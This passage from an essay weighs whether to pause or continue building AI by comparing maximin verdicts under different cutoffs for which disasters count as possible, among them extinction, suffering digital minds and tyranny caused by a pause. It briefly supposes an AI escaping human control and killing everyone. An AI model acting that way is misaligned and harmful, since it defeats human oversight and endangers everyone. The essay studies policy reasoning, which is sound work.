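The strict cutoff removes every hell but leaves extinction in place, because an AI could kill everyone without creating any victims or keeping anyone alive for thousands of years, whether or not programs can suffer. Maximin then favours pausing, as it did before we considered astronomical suffering, provided that the pause rules out extinction. A temporary halt may not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that progress is sometimes much faster than past trends suggest, and that new methods of building AI might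 need far less computing power, which would make a halt harder to enforce. If people could still lose control of AI after the halt, both options could end in extinction and they tie again.

Supporters of a halt usually avoid this problem by using probabilities. The same proposal holds that even a 10% chance of human extinction should justify global enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that humanity will "probably lose" if it soon faces loss of control, war between great powers, catastrophic misuse and the lock-in of bad values. On this reasoning, a halt that reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would be well worth it. Under maximin, the reduction would make no difference, because extinction would still be possible.

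### The judgments people dispute

Several entries in the middling column depend on whether programs can suffer. McClelland describes a common proposal to take precautions once the probability that an AI system is sentient passes some threshold. But nobody knows how to determine that probability, so we can't say with confidence which systems pass. The proposal also requires only fairly modest precautions, and a worldwide halt would not be modest. So it gives little help to someone deciding whether the digital workers should count against building.

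People also disagree about whether to leave suffering out. Vinding criticises debates about a pause for dividing the future into "doom" and "non-doom". The strict cutoff makes the same division, since a future full of miserable digital workers would count as no worse than survival. Someone who shares Vinding's worry about futures under human control will think that using the strict column assumes the answer.

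Whether a ban on building AI could hold is a political forecast. It probably matters more than any other entry in the table, because if a ban fails, all the ways building AI could lead to a worst case are possible again.

### Choosing a cutoff to suit a conclusion

Someone who already prefers one option can use the table to pick the cutoff that supports it. An advocate of pausing can choose the strict cutoff, which removes every hell and keeps extinction. An advocate of building can choose the permissive one, accept the tie and break it by citing AI's benefits. A still stricter cutoff, which counts only disasters with a close precedent, would also remove extinction by AI, and maximin could then favour building. Betz notes that the line between possible and impossible outcomes can influence a decision as much as the decision rule does.

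The strict cutoff is open to suspicion because it separates hell from extinction exactly where an advocate of pausing needs it to, yet it keeps the assumption that people could lose control of AI, which is also unsettled. One can still defend the cutoff by arguing that claims about computer minds and the distant future are unusually hard to check.

People can be biased about which dangers they count without being dishonest. Hansson describes the fallacy of noticing the possibilities that support one's existing view and neglecting the rest. Someone who has spent years thinking about AI disasters can describe a dozen of them in detail, and may find the dangers of a pause vague by comparison because they have thought about them less. Hansson also observes that when people attack a mere possibility argument, its defenders often try to strengthen it. A person who warns that cigarettes *can* kill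 might add that about half of smokers die early from smoking. That response is fair because it adds evidence, but it isn't fair to lower the standard of evidence when a favourite danger fails to meet it.

One safeguard is to fix the cutoff before working out what it implies, as researchers register a plan before they collect data. But most people who follow the debate already know roughly which cutoff helps which side, so they could choose a convenient one in advance. They could reduce this problem by first using other cases to set the cutoff, such as antibiotics in animal feed or the safety of particle colliders, and then applying it to AI without changes. Hansson's suggestion to check an argument against other technologies serves a similar purpose.

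The other safeguard is to apply the same cutoff to both options. Reducing Suffering's essay on precaution argues that placing a strong burden of proof on only one side can lead to extreme conclusions. An advocate of building who demands experiments before counting a malicious AI needs comparable evidence before counting a tyranny caused by the pause.

A cutoff can favor one option even when it is applied to both in the same way. For example, a rule might count only dangers with historical precedents. Tyranny has many precedents and superhuman AI has none, so the rule removes far more dangers from the list for building than from the list for pausing. The chooser can at least show this by publishing the verdict under several cutoffs, along with the entries that would have to change to reverse it.
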